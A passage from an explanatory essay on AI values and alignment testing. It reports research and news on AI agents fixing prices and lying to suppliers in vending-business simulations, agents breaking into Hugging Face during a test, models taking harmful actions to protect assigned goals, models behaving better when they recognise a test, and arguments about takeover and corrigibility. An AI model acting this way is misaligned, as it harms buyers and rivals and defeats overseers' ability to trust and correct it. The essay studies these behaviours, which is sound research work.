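From this we can calculate what each firm earns at different prices. The competitive price is about $1.47. When both firms charge it, each earns about $22 a round, and neither can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92. At that price each firm earns about $34, while buyers pay more and buy less. But either firm could then cut its price to $1.66 and earn $41 in that round, leaving its competitor with $20. The high price therefore lasts only if both firms expect a cut to start a price war.

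Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a pricing agent under two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made the user's long-run profit the top priority. One then repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level in both cases, but they were substantially higher with the reminder about profit, and the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. Neither set of instructions mentioned colluding. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

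The researchers then rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with ones from other runs, chosen because the notes warned against price wars. With these notes, the agent set substantially higher prices. Avoiding price wars was therefore part of the reason the agents set high prices, not just something they wrote down.

Obedience to instructions explains much of this behaviour. High prices are more profitable, so an agent that takes "maximise profit" literally has a reason to keep them high, and small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how high they went. Imitation of people is also a plausible explanation. Fish and colleagues cite a survey in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices up, while the others preferred undercutting. They say it is still an open question what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars.

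Sellers can coordinate on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several products divided the market between them, again without being told to.

None of these agents lied or broke a promise. Two human shopkeepers who tracked each other's prices might have ended up charging what the agents did, and buyers would have been no better off.

### The vending businesses

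Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had models run real and simulated vending businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. Its mild instructions were to generate profits by stocking popular products. Andon Labs also ran its own vending machines. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), staff could still check almost every exchange with a customer because there were so few machines.

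The instructions for the simulation, Vending-Bench 2, are much harsher, telling the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a simulated year. Only the final balance counts towards the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands among the difficulties. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's part in Anthropic's safety testing, describes instructions for one such contest that threatened unprofitable agents with shutdown.

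Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the price-fixer in Marks and colleagues' example, turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500. According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it bought only from them, at more than 500 units a month, and got 40 per cent off, though it was also buying from others. It quoted competing prices for crisps, but those prices appeared nowhere in the simulation. It also avoided paying refunds and listed this in its review of the year as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. Its price cartel in the Arena included all three of its competitors.

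A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a way to control a competitor's prices without an agreement. According to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026), it turned the competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supply.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that, of the tactics Andon Labs had found in earlier Claude models, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less often. Its successor, Claude Fable 5, partly reversed this improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted less, and planned to make a competitor dependent on its supplies. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap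 at least that large about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved much better, never agreeing to fix prices in five Arena runs against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 accepted Fable 5's invitation to fix prices but never proposed a cartel itself. Fable 5 finished last of the three despite colluding. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 had also beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman is not a neutral source, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

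But a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less scrupulous when it competed in July 2026 against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take the other sellers' customers. The betrayal hurt those sellers, while buyers saved a cent and still paid 64 cents more than the drinks had cost.

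Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished first with a balance of $11,182. The Japanese site TechFeed explains that $11,182 was the model's average when running a business alone. In the contest, Sol came first with about $7,400, while Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200.

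### Why the vending agents cheated

Telling an agent to do whatever it takes, and threatening to shut it down if it earns too little, comes close to asking for ruthlessness. Decent people also bluff in board games, where everyone has accepted bluffing. A fair test of obedience would give the same model both the Vending-Bench wording and the milder wording from Anthropic's shop. The tests so far can't be used for this because they also differed in model and setting.

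Obedience can't be the whole explanation, because agents given the same goal in the same contest behaved very differently. Fable 5 proposed cartels, Opus 4.8 joined them and GPT-5.5 refused. These differences most likely come from the models' training, although nobody outside the companies can tell which part of it. Andon Labs thinks models behave badly when training has rewarded them for it, and then produce excuses. That fits the experiments on training models to win, but the vending tests can't confirm it because they didn't vary the training.

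The tactics look human. Buyers have long invented better offers from elsewhere, and wholesalers have long squeezed shops that depended on them. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered presenting it as "market stabilization", a euphemism that a human cartel might use. The models probably learned these methods by imitating people, but that doesn't explain why one model used them and another didn't, since all of them were trained on text about the same kinds of business practices.

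Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a refund because the customers were part of the simulation. But it refused to defraud a simulated insurer, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Awareness of the simulation therefore can't be the only thing that determined what it was willing to do. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, whether or not it is the most harmful.

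Agents have also harmed a real organisation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents did this mainly to understand how the test was scored.

### Harm in defence of an assigned goal

The vending tests mix many influences in one long scenario. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) separated some of them in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They combined 14 goals with 18 harmful actions to make 252 conflicts. In each conflict, as in the blackmail tests, a model could keep its goal only by doing the harm. The stakes ranged from short delays and routine disruptions to life-threatening injuries and 100 deaths. All the results come from one 2024 model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

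They first had the model compare the goals with one another, asking which would be worse to lose, and then compare the harms, asking which was more severe. This gave each goal a score for importance, *G*, and each harm a score for severity, *H*. They then tested whether the two scores could predict the model's choice through a simple sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{do the harm})}{P(\text{refuse})}\approx a+b\,G-c\,H.$$

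If the right-hand side comes to 1, the model has a 73 per cent probability of doing the harm. A more severe harm that lowers the right-hand side by 2, to −1, reduces the probability to 27 per cent. The formula has only three adjustable numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, but it explained 56 per cent of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had held back. Importance alone explained 23 per cent and severity alone 30 per cent.

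The model weighed the importance of its goal against the severity of the harm, rather than protecting the goal at any harm, as simple obedience would predict, or refusing to do harm however important the goal. The goals in earlier safety tests fell near the middle of the importance scale, so this model would probably have done more harm in those tests if the goals had been more important, and less if they had been trivial.

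The researchers also tested whether the model's choice of a single letter, A or B, predicted what it would do. They inserted one of the two answers into the conversation and asked the model to act. It took the harmful action about 98 per cent of the time after the harmful answer and about 3 per cent of the time after the refusal. These results match much more closely than models' professed values and their advice did, perhaps because the model was choosing an action both times rather than stating its values.

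The models' behavior depended heavily on how the researchers presented a conflict. They put 94 of the conflicts into fictional scenarios and varied how the model had to respond and how much it had to find out for itself.

| What the model had to do | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Pick one of two answers | 37.5 |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8 |
| Issue a command to a software tool | 73.8 |
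| Act in a mailbox, with the harmful action stated as the only way to keep the goal | 45.3 |
| Act in a mailbox, with the relevant emails open but the solution left unstated | 25.4 |
| Act in a mailbox, and find the emails first | 2.8 |

In 84 per cent of the runs behind the 2.8 per cent figure, the model neither did the harm nor refused to, mostly because it never reached the dilemma. Roughly one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm. A more capable agent would probably reach the dilemma more often, and the 2.8 per cent figure is weak evidence of what it would do then.

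This model refused more often when a conflict was part of a story than when the same conflict was posed as a bare question. If models harm people because they have read stories about treacherous AIs, we might expect fewer refusals in fiction, although a scenario about an office inbox may be too unlike science fiction to have that effect.

The Qwen model's rate of harmful responses rose from 48 to 74 per cent when it had to issue a command instead of writing a sentence. The scenario and goal were the same both times, so an order to win can't explain the increase. The result is consistent with what Anthropic's researchers suspect, that safety training on chat carries over poorly to agents. However, Qwen was developed by a different company with different training, and nobody has yet tested whether more safety training on tool use would close the gap in this model.

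## How a model's agreement with human values is tested

Jaipersaud and Creager's model did harm more often when it had to issue a command to a software tool than when it answered in free text, so the two tests gave different pictures of the same model. Other methods of testing values differ even more from one another. The easiest is to give the model an opinion poll, which shows only what views it claims to hold. A benchmark of moral judgement shows whether it knows what people would condemn. To find out whether it acts on a value, researchers have to put that value in conflict with something else and observe what the model chooses.

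### Comparing answers with opinion polls

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine early models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American polls. For each question, they compared the probability that a model gave to each answer with the share of people who had picked it.

Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, treats the answers as steps on a ladder. It is the smallest amount of movement that turns one set of shares into the other. Suppose a poll asks how much people worry about crime (the figures are invented):

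| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Model | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% |

To turn the first row into the second, we move 30 per cent of the people two steps, from "a great deal" to "not too much". The distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. With four answers nobody can move more than three steps, so the agreement on this question is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. The full score averages this over all the questions in a set *Q*:

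$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(q)}{N(q)-1}\right),$$

where *W*(*q*) is the distance on question *q* and *N*(*q*) is the number of answers to that question.

On most topics, the models' answers matched those of the American public about as well as Democrats' and Republicans' answers match each other on climate change. Training on human feedback made the match worse. OpenAI's base model davinci had an agreement score of 0.77 with both very conservative and very liberal people, while text-davinci-003, which was further trained on human ratings, scored 0.66 with very conservative people and 0.71 with very liberal people.

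Part of that fall may come from how the score treats certainty. If half the public answers "a great deal" and half "not at all", a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, whichever answer it gives, and so would any single member of the public. To score higher, the model has to vary its answers as a crowd does, and text-davinci-003 rarely did. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. Answering like a crowd is useful for simulating a poll, but someone who wants advice about their father's care home needs a consistent answer.

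The score also compares answers one question at a time. A model could match the share of people who want lower taxes and the share who want more public spending, yet combine the two views in ways real people seldom do. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns against mistaking a high score on such a measure for alignment.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 47 Americans and ten models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a questionnaire that psychologists designed to measure ten basic values. Respondents read short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to them. The models ranked independence of thought, concern for everyone's welfare and kindness to people close to them highest, and power and tradition near the bottom. The models' average profile had a correlation of 0.91 with the Americans' average, where 1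 would be a perfect match.

### Whose answers count

The average of 47 people's values may not resemble any one person's. In Huang and colleagues' study, the correlation between two participants' values ranged from −0.79, which means nearly opposite priorities, to 0.98. A model that matches the average therefore agrees well with some people and badly with others.

Countries have the same problem. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted respondents to the World Values Survey into five types with different priorities, and found that each country had its own mix of these types. So "Egyptian values" may describe an average across several types of Egyptians.

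A model can also match a country's values by coincidence. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers about different countries with the countries' actual values on six scales. The models' answers clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. A model could therefore closely match a country with middling values without having learned anything about it. The study proposes a score that accounts for this tendency.

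Researchers can also name a country in the instructions and check whether the model's answers move closer to those of people there. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) sets up this comparison for GPT-5.4 and three other models, using 101 survey questions and 13 countries, including Kenya and Argentina. In the older American study, asking models to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only modestly, and their answers still matched those of widowed people and people over 65 poorly.

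A closer match to human opinion isn't always better. Santurkar and colleagues point out that nobody should want a model to match racist views, and that no model can agree with both Democrats and Republicans about abortion. Polls also measure only the values people say they hold, not whether they act on them.

### Wording, answer order and forced choice

Polls work on people because most people will pick one of the answers offered, but language models often don't. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned" and no neutral option. When the request didn't force a choice, four models never picked an answer, and even the most compliant model didn't pick one for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of the replies that didn't pick an answer,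 63 per cent gave arguments for both sides.

Most earlier researchers had told the model to pick one option. Röttger and colleagues tried several versions of this instruction, the strongest of which warned that if the model didn't pick, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped answering when the request included threats, while the GPT-4 versions rarely complied with any version. An answer that researchers have to force from a model is poor evidence that it has a settled opinion.

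Small changes in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, it gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements, and the small model Mistral 7B did so on 14.

The researchers then had both models write blog posts and opinion pieces instead of picking an option. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. Random variation would have produced changes in both directions, so the format probably shifted the answers, either towards agreement in the multiple-choice version or towards disagreement in the written pieces.

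However, both models stayed in the same quarter of the compass, economically left and socially libertarian, through all the rewordings of the multiple-choice test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test partly by citing evidence that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. It also argues that free text would be impractical for a study with millions of responses. A questionnaire can therefore support a rough claim about which way a model leans, but a claim about its view of a specific issue, such as marriage or taxes, requires testing more than one wording.

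The order of the options can also matter, since a model may favour whichever comes first. Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options and found that their overall results held, while Röttger and colleagues cite other studies in which the order did change models' answers. Both can be true, because an average over 1,498 questions can stay about the same even when many individual answers change. People's answers vary too. When Huang and colleagues repeated a few questions with the options in a new order, participants gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time.

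Newer models' questionnaire answers still change with the wording. When Huang and colleagues phrased each request in five ways, scores typically varied by 9.3 per cent of their average on the questionnaire, but by only 2.5 per cent when the models chose between actions in a dilemma. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether a model's apparent agreement with a culture holds when the test changes, and whether agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others. They found significant problems with the survey method and concluded that researchers need to check its results much more systematically.

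### Scoring moral judgement

Benchmarks of moral judgement present a model with situations that people have already judged and measure how often it reaches the same verdict. The best known is ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. Unlike polls, these benchmarks have answers that their makers consider right.

A good score shows that the model knows what people approve of. Huang and colleagues tested similar knowledge with 3,000 dilemmas from the forum site Reddit. They gave four models a value, such as security, and asked them which of four actions best expressed it. The models were right 88.7 per cent of the time. Two human experts averaged 91.3 per cent on a sample of 50 questions, so the models were almost as good at recognising values in action. David, who wrote Linda's lukewarm reference, would probably have done well on this test too.

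The models did slightly worse when the researchers told them to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9 points on average and by 6.6 points for achievement. Huang and colleagues interpret this as resistance to playing the role. But someone who cares deeply about achievement may still take a day off to visit a sick friend, so some of the answers counted as errors may be realistic.

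A model can also score well on a benchmark through a habit unrelated to morality. Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no", whatever the moral question. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions of the form "Is it all right to …?", and the human judges answered "no" to 80 of them. A model that always answers "no" would score 80 per cent. If the researchers reworded some questions so that "yes" was right half the time, its score would drop to 50 per cent. The judges' answers also count as correct even when the judges were mistaken, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce their mistakes.

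### Watching what a model chooses

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models and notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or socially desirable answers.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models say they hold with the values their choices reflect. To study choices, the researchers used AIRiskDilemmas, a collection that Chiu and colleagues built from questions such as whether an AI would lie to save a sick child. Each dilemma offers two actions that serve different values, and the model's choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the others. The results of 3,000 dilemmas are then used to rank 16 values, much as chess players are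 ranked by their wins and losses. The researchers also asked each model directly which of two values mattered more, and made a second ranking from the answers.

They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings. Suppose a model states the order truthfulness, privacy, protection, creativity, but its choices put protection first and leave the others in the same order. Protection has moved two places, and truthfulness and privacy one each, so the squares add up to 6 and *ρ* is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Identical rankings would give 1 and reversed ones −1.

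When models had to pick a side in both the direct questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between Llama-3.1-405B's stated ranking and its choices in the dilemmas was only about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer the direct questions with "equal" or "it depends". The dilemmas still required a choice, so the model's behavior there did not change. The correlation had been low because the stated ranking included forced answers to comparisons on which the model had no clear preference.

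When the models could also answer "it depends" in the dilemmas, many correlations dropped to about zero or below. Some models gave that answer so often that few choices remained to rank, so their low correlations reflect a lack of evidence more than hypocrisy. The 0.7 figure may be too high because it leaves out the comparisons on which the model was least sure.

The researchers also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions so that the model could follow it in the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less closely, and consistently did so for Claude models. The 16 values came from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, so the ranking shows which of the developers' values a model puts first, but it is little evidence about people at large.

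Huang and colleagues gave both tests, the questionnaire and the choice of actions, to people as well as models. The correlation between the values people or models stated in the questionnaire and those reflected in their actions was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Since people also have a gap between their stated values and their actions, such a gap in a model isn't evidence that its values are unlike human ones.

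Some options may have been bad advice, which would explain the results without inherited human hypocrisy. All ten models chose almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.99, and the people's average choices matched the models' just as closely. In a dilemma about credit card debt, the action that expresses pleasure-seeking is likely to be a poor idea, and even someone who loves pleasure can see that. If the quality of the advice decided most choices, they would have little connection with the questionnaire answers, whether a person or a model was choosing.

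Free text avoids fixed options, but someone has to decide which values a text expresses. Rakshit and colleagues faced this problem when they compared the values models stated with the dialogue the models then wrote. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, tried to detect 19 values in sentences from news articles and political manifestos, and their best system scored 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A dialogue gives more context than one sentence, and Yeste and Rosso tested only small language models. Still, a study that relies on automatic labels should report how often people agree with those labels.

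### Working backwards from a white lie

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inferred how models weigh honesty against kindness from what the models chose to say about bad cakes. In each scenario, a baker asks an expert how the cake tasted. The prompt gives the model the expert's true rating, from one to five stars, and the model picks the expert's reply from eight phrases such as "amazing" and "not amazing".

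The method uses a formula that Yoon and colleagues developed for people in 2020. Each phrase *u* gets a total score

$$U(u)=\omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u)+\omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u).$$

The first term, for honesty, is the logarithm of the chance that the baker works out the true rating. The second, for kindness, is the rating that the phrase would lead her to expect on average. The last, for self-presentation, measures how well the phrase shows her the mixture of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to convey. The weights *ω* represent how much the speaker cares about each. The higher a phrase's score, the more likely the speaker is to choose it.

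Here is an invented example for a one-star cake, with self-presentation left out. The last three columns give the total score for different weights on honesty and kindness.

| Phrase | Chance she concludes one star | Average rating she concludes | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | **0.06** | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2.2 | −0.52 | **0.84** | 1.52 |
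| "Amazing" | 0.1% | 4.8 | −4.57 | 0.12 | **2.46** |

A speaker who cares mostly about honesty prefers "terrible", one who also wants to be kind prefers "not amazing", and a flatterer prefers "amazing". Murthy and colleagues worked backward from a model's choices. They counted how often it chose each phrase for each true rating, then found the weights that would make those counts most likely.

Models that reasoned before answering presented themselves as more honest than models that didn't, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When told to make someone feel good, all the model families put much more weight on appearing kind and less on being informative. The researchers had predicted that sycophancy would produce this pattern, and a small amount of reasoning strengthened it. People given the same goals also shifted, but less.

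Murthy and colleagues also trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using every combination of two collections of rated answers and two training methods, for eight runs in total. The weights the models gave to honesty, kindness and self-presentation changed most in the first quarter of training. Ratings that stressed truthfulness raised the weight on honesty, and ratings that stressed harmlessness raised the weight on kindness. But Qwen kept more weight on honesty and less on self-presentation than Llama, whichever ratings and method the researchers used.

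So the models' earlier training had an effect that this round did not remove. But that earlier training included post-training by the models' developers, so the difference may not come from the human text they were trained on. Each run also made only one pass over the ratings, and a longer run might have brought the models closer together.

### When values and mistakes look the same

Murthy and colleagues could infer weights only because the formula assumes how a speaker gets from values to words. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that nobody can do without some assumption of this kind. They describe a person as a set of values *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the values into behaviour *π* and contains all the person's biases and mistakes:

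$$p(R)=\pi.$$

An observer sees only *π*, and many pairs of values and planners produce it. For example:

- She values honesty and does what serves her values best, so she says the cake is terrible.
- She values dishonesty and does what serves her values worst, so she says the cake is terrible.

The same reversal works for any behaviour. If −*p* is the planner that treats every set of values as its opposite, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the two descriptions always predict the same behaviour.

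Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity can't rule out the second description, although most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reversing both the values and the planner makes that program only slightly longer. Some absurd descriptions probably have shorter programs than the sensible one, such as that she has no values and just behaves as she does, or that she values whatever she does and never makes a mistake.

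A sensible description of human behavior is long because it has to include the size of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. We would call that an error, but the same sales records would also fit the assumption that people never err and just have strange preferences about prices.

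The same ambiguity affects any attempt to learn human values from human behaviour. A manager who rejects applicants for writing in African American English may care about standard English for its own sake, or may wrongly believe that these applicants would do the job badly. The hiring records don't show which. A model trained to predict the records learns to reject these applicants, but not whether the manager would be ashamed of rejecting them.

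*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where an engineer can use either of two theories that make all the same predictions. But it matters a lot whether a machine built to help the cake critic models her as valuing honesty or dishonesty.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share some assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. A few of these assumptions might narrow the possibilities enough for data to decide among those left. Assuming that people usually get what they want in easy, familiar choices would rule out the critic who always does what serves her values worst. Assuming that regret is usually a sign of a mistake would help with the manager, and human writing is full of regrets, apologies and complaints.

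These assumptions are modest but not neutral, because someone still has to decide whose regrets to take into account. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is less of an obstacle to testing whether a model has inherited a value, because inheriting a value requires only a disposition to act on it. A tester can check whether the model writes fair references without settling whether it values fairness. But they imagined an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation, while a tester sees what a model does in only a few situations, all of which are tests.

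### Models that recognise a test

People describe themselves more favourably in surveys than their conduct justifies. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues found a similar bias in language models, as Mahajan and colleagues note. A model that detects a test of its conduct might likewise behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. (The numbers are invented.) The test will show a rate of

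$$0.8\times 0+0.2\times 10\%=2\%,$$

a fifth of the rate that its users will face.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers in its vending business were simulated. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and misbehaves in 20 per cent of those, but misbehaves in 5 per cent of real situations and of tests it doesn't recognise. The measured rate is then 17 per cent. So testers can't assume the real rate is at least as high as the measured one.

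Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested helps, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A better check is to vary how realistic a scenario is, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Testers can also start from real conversations, as OpenAI did for its tests of deception, but editing a conversation into a dilemma can still make it recognisable as a test.

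### Telling an inherited value from a trained answer

Suppose a model scores only if its client gets a job, yet it writes a warm reference for Linda, who wants the same job. It may have learned to be fair from what people write about colleagues and betrayal, or it may have learned in post-training that an assistant should sound kind in references. To begin to tell these explanations apart, researchers also need references the model writes for Linda when the client isn't competing with her. If its references are lukewarm only when the two are competing, the rivalry is the cause.

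Testers would then repeat the task with different names and wordings, in a chat and through an email tool, and with the model allowed to decline to write. The materials should include Linda's employment record so that readers can check whether the model left out her best work.

Some of the test situations should be very different from anything in post-training, because a model that has learned only a narrow response is likely to fail in them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed anyone in scenarios like those it had trained on, but in unfamiliar ones it misbehaved much more often than a model without that training. A model that stays fair in unfamiliar situations has a broader disposition, but that disposition could still have come from post-training.

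To find out whether a model's disposition comes from human writing, researchers have to change the writing it is trained on. Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI. To test fairness between colleagues in the same way, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text with most condemnations of betraying colleagues removed, then give both the same post-training. If the second model wrote colder references about rivals than the first, the missing text would be the likely cause. If both wrote equally warm references, post-training would be enough to explain the warmth.

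The researchers could then reward both models for getting their clients hired, and record how many rounds of training pass before the references become cold in tone. They would need several models of each kind, because models trained on the same text can differ by chance.

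## Would human-like values make a powerful system safe?

If experiments with Linda's reference showed that a model's fairness comes from human writing and lasts through training for success, that would be good news for Linda. It would be weaker evidence about a system far more powerful than any person. A small difference between its values and ours might matter more as its power grew, and people don't always behave well with power.

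In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Joe Carlsmith calls a motive human-like if it uses a human concept, even if people don't have that motive. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have a human-like motive if it meant by "paperclip" what we mean, although no person has ever had that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's training methods would produce motives that are human-like even in this sense.

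### Motives that match only where someone tested them

Carlsmith sets out their argument as follows. Training produces a messy mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores. These drives lead to behaviour people like in the situations that training covered. But a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would have so many more options that it would constantly face new situations. At least one of its drives would probably be open-ended, so that a little more matter and energy would always satisfy it slightly better. The AI would be able to take over the world, and what it then built would be worthless to us.

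Yudkowsky and Soares think new technology can reveal how odd such drives are, as ice cream did with the human taste for sweetness. If an AI agent that sells kettles came to want customers to say yes, it would have to offer them something acceptable as long as it could only talk to them. If it could reshape the world, it might get far more yeses from machines built only to say yes.

This argument draws on an older one about the fragility of value. Carlsmith's earlier essay *An even deeper atheism* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that losing just one dimension of human value could make the future worthless. For example, an AI that valued good experiences but had no notion of boredom might replay the best one forever.

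A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the worth of a future is

$$W=p\times v,$$

where *p* is the resources spent on pleasure, *v* is the resources spent on variety, and there are 10 units to spend. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives 25. A system that leaves out variety spends all 10 units on pleasure, and *W* is zero. But a system that values both and merely overrates pleasure, by maximising $p^{0.9}v^{0.1}$, spends 9 units on pleasure and 1 on variety. It achieves 9, which is a serious loss but not a total one. If worth were the sum *p* + *v* instead, leaving out variety would cost nothing.

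So the damage depends on which mistake the system makes and how the parts of value combine. Carlsmith cites researcher Katja Grace's related point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a general argument is extremal Goodhart, the idea that two standards can give the same results for ordinary options but completely different results for extreme ones. A very strong optimiser finds those extreme options, where a weak one would choose among ordinary ones. Carlsmith thinks nobody has yet worked this argument out rigorously.

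Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't rely much on near misses, because he expects current methods to miss by more.

### A system that refuses

Carlsmith, who wrote his reply shortly before joining Anthropic, accepts much of this. He grants that slightly wrong long-term goals would lead to a nearly worthless world if a system pursued them hard enough, and he thinks current training may well produce strange motives. But he is less sure of this than Yudkowsky and Soares are. Evolution couldn't aim our ancestors directly at having descendants, because they had no concept of reproductive fitness. A language model, however, learns what honesty means early in its training. The AI misconduct he had seen also mostly served goals that people can understand, such as finishing a task. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits that pattern, if METR is right that the agents were mainly trying to understand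 how their test was scored.

Carlsmith's main objection would hold even if the AI's motives were strange. The argument he disputes concerns what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, which people would have to trust to run the future without correction. Carlsmith wants developers to build a "corrigible" system instead, which follows instructions and rejects rogue actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Its most important motives would concern its own actions rather than the state of the world in a thousand years.

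Someone who refuses to lie has a motive of this kind. If a statement would be a lie, she doesn't make it, even if refusing now will lead her to tell five lies later. She isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number she tells.

Carlsmith thinks such motives can survive small errors. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. This AI might still refuse to tell the lies that would help it take over. People also differ slightly in what they count as honest, and we still trust some people in unusual situations. Carlsmith compares this to an image recognition program, which can reliably recognise cats in new photographs even if its concept of a cat is slightly wrong. The same error might matter much more if the program had to produce the most cat-like image possible.

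On this view, human values are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Even an AI with perfect long-term goals would have reasons to seize power, since power is useful for almost any goal. If it did, it would use that power well, but people would still have lost control.

### How easy takeover would be

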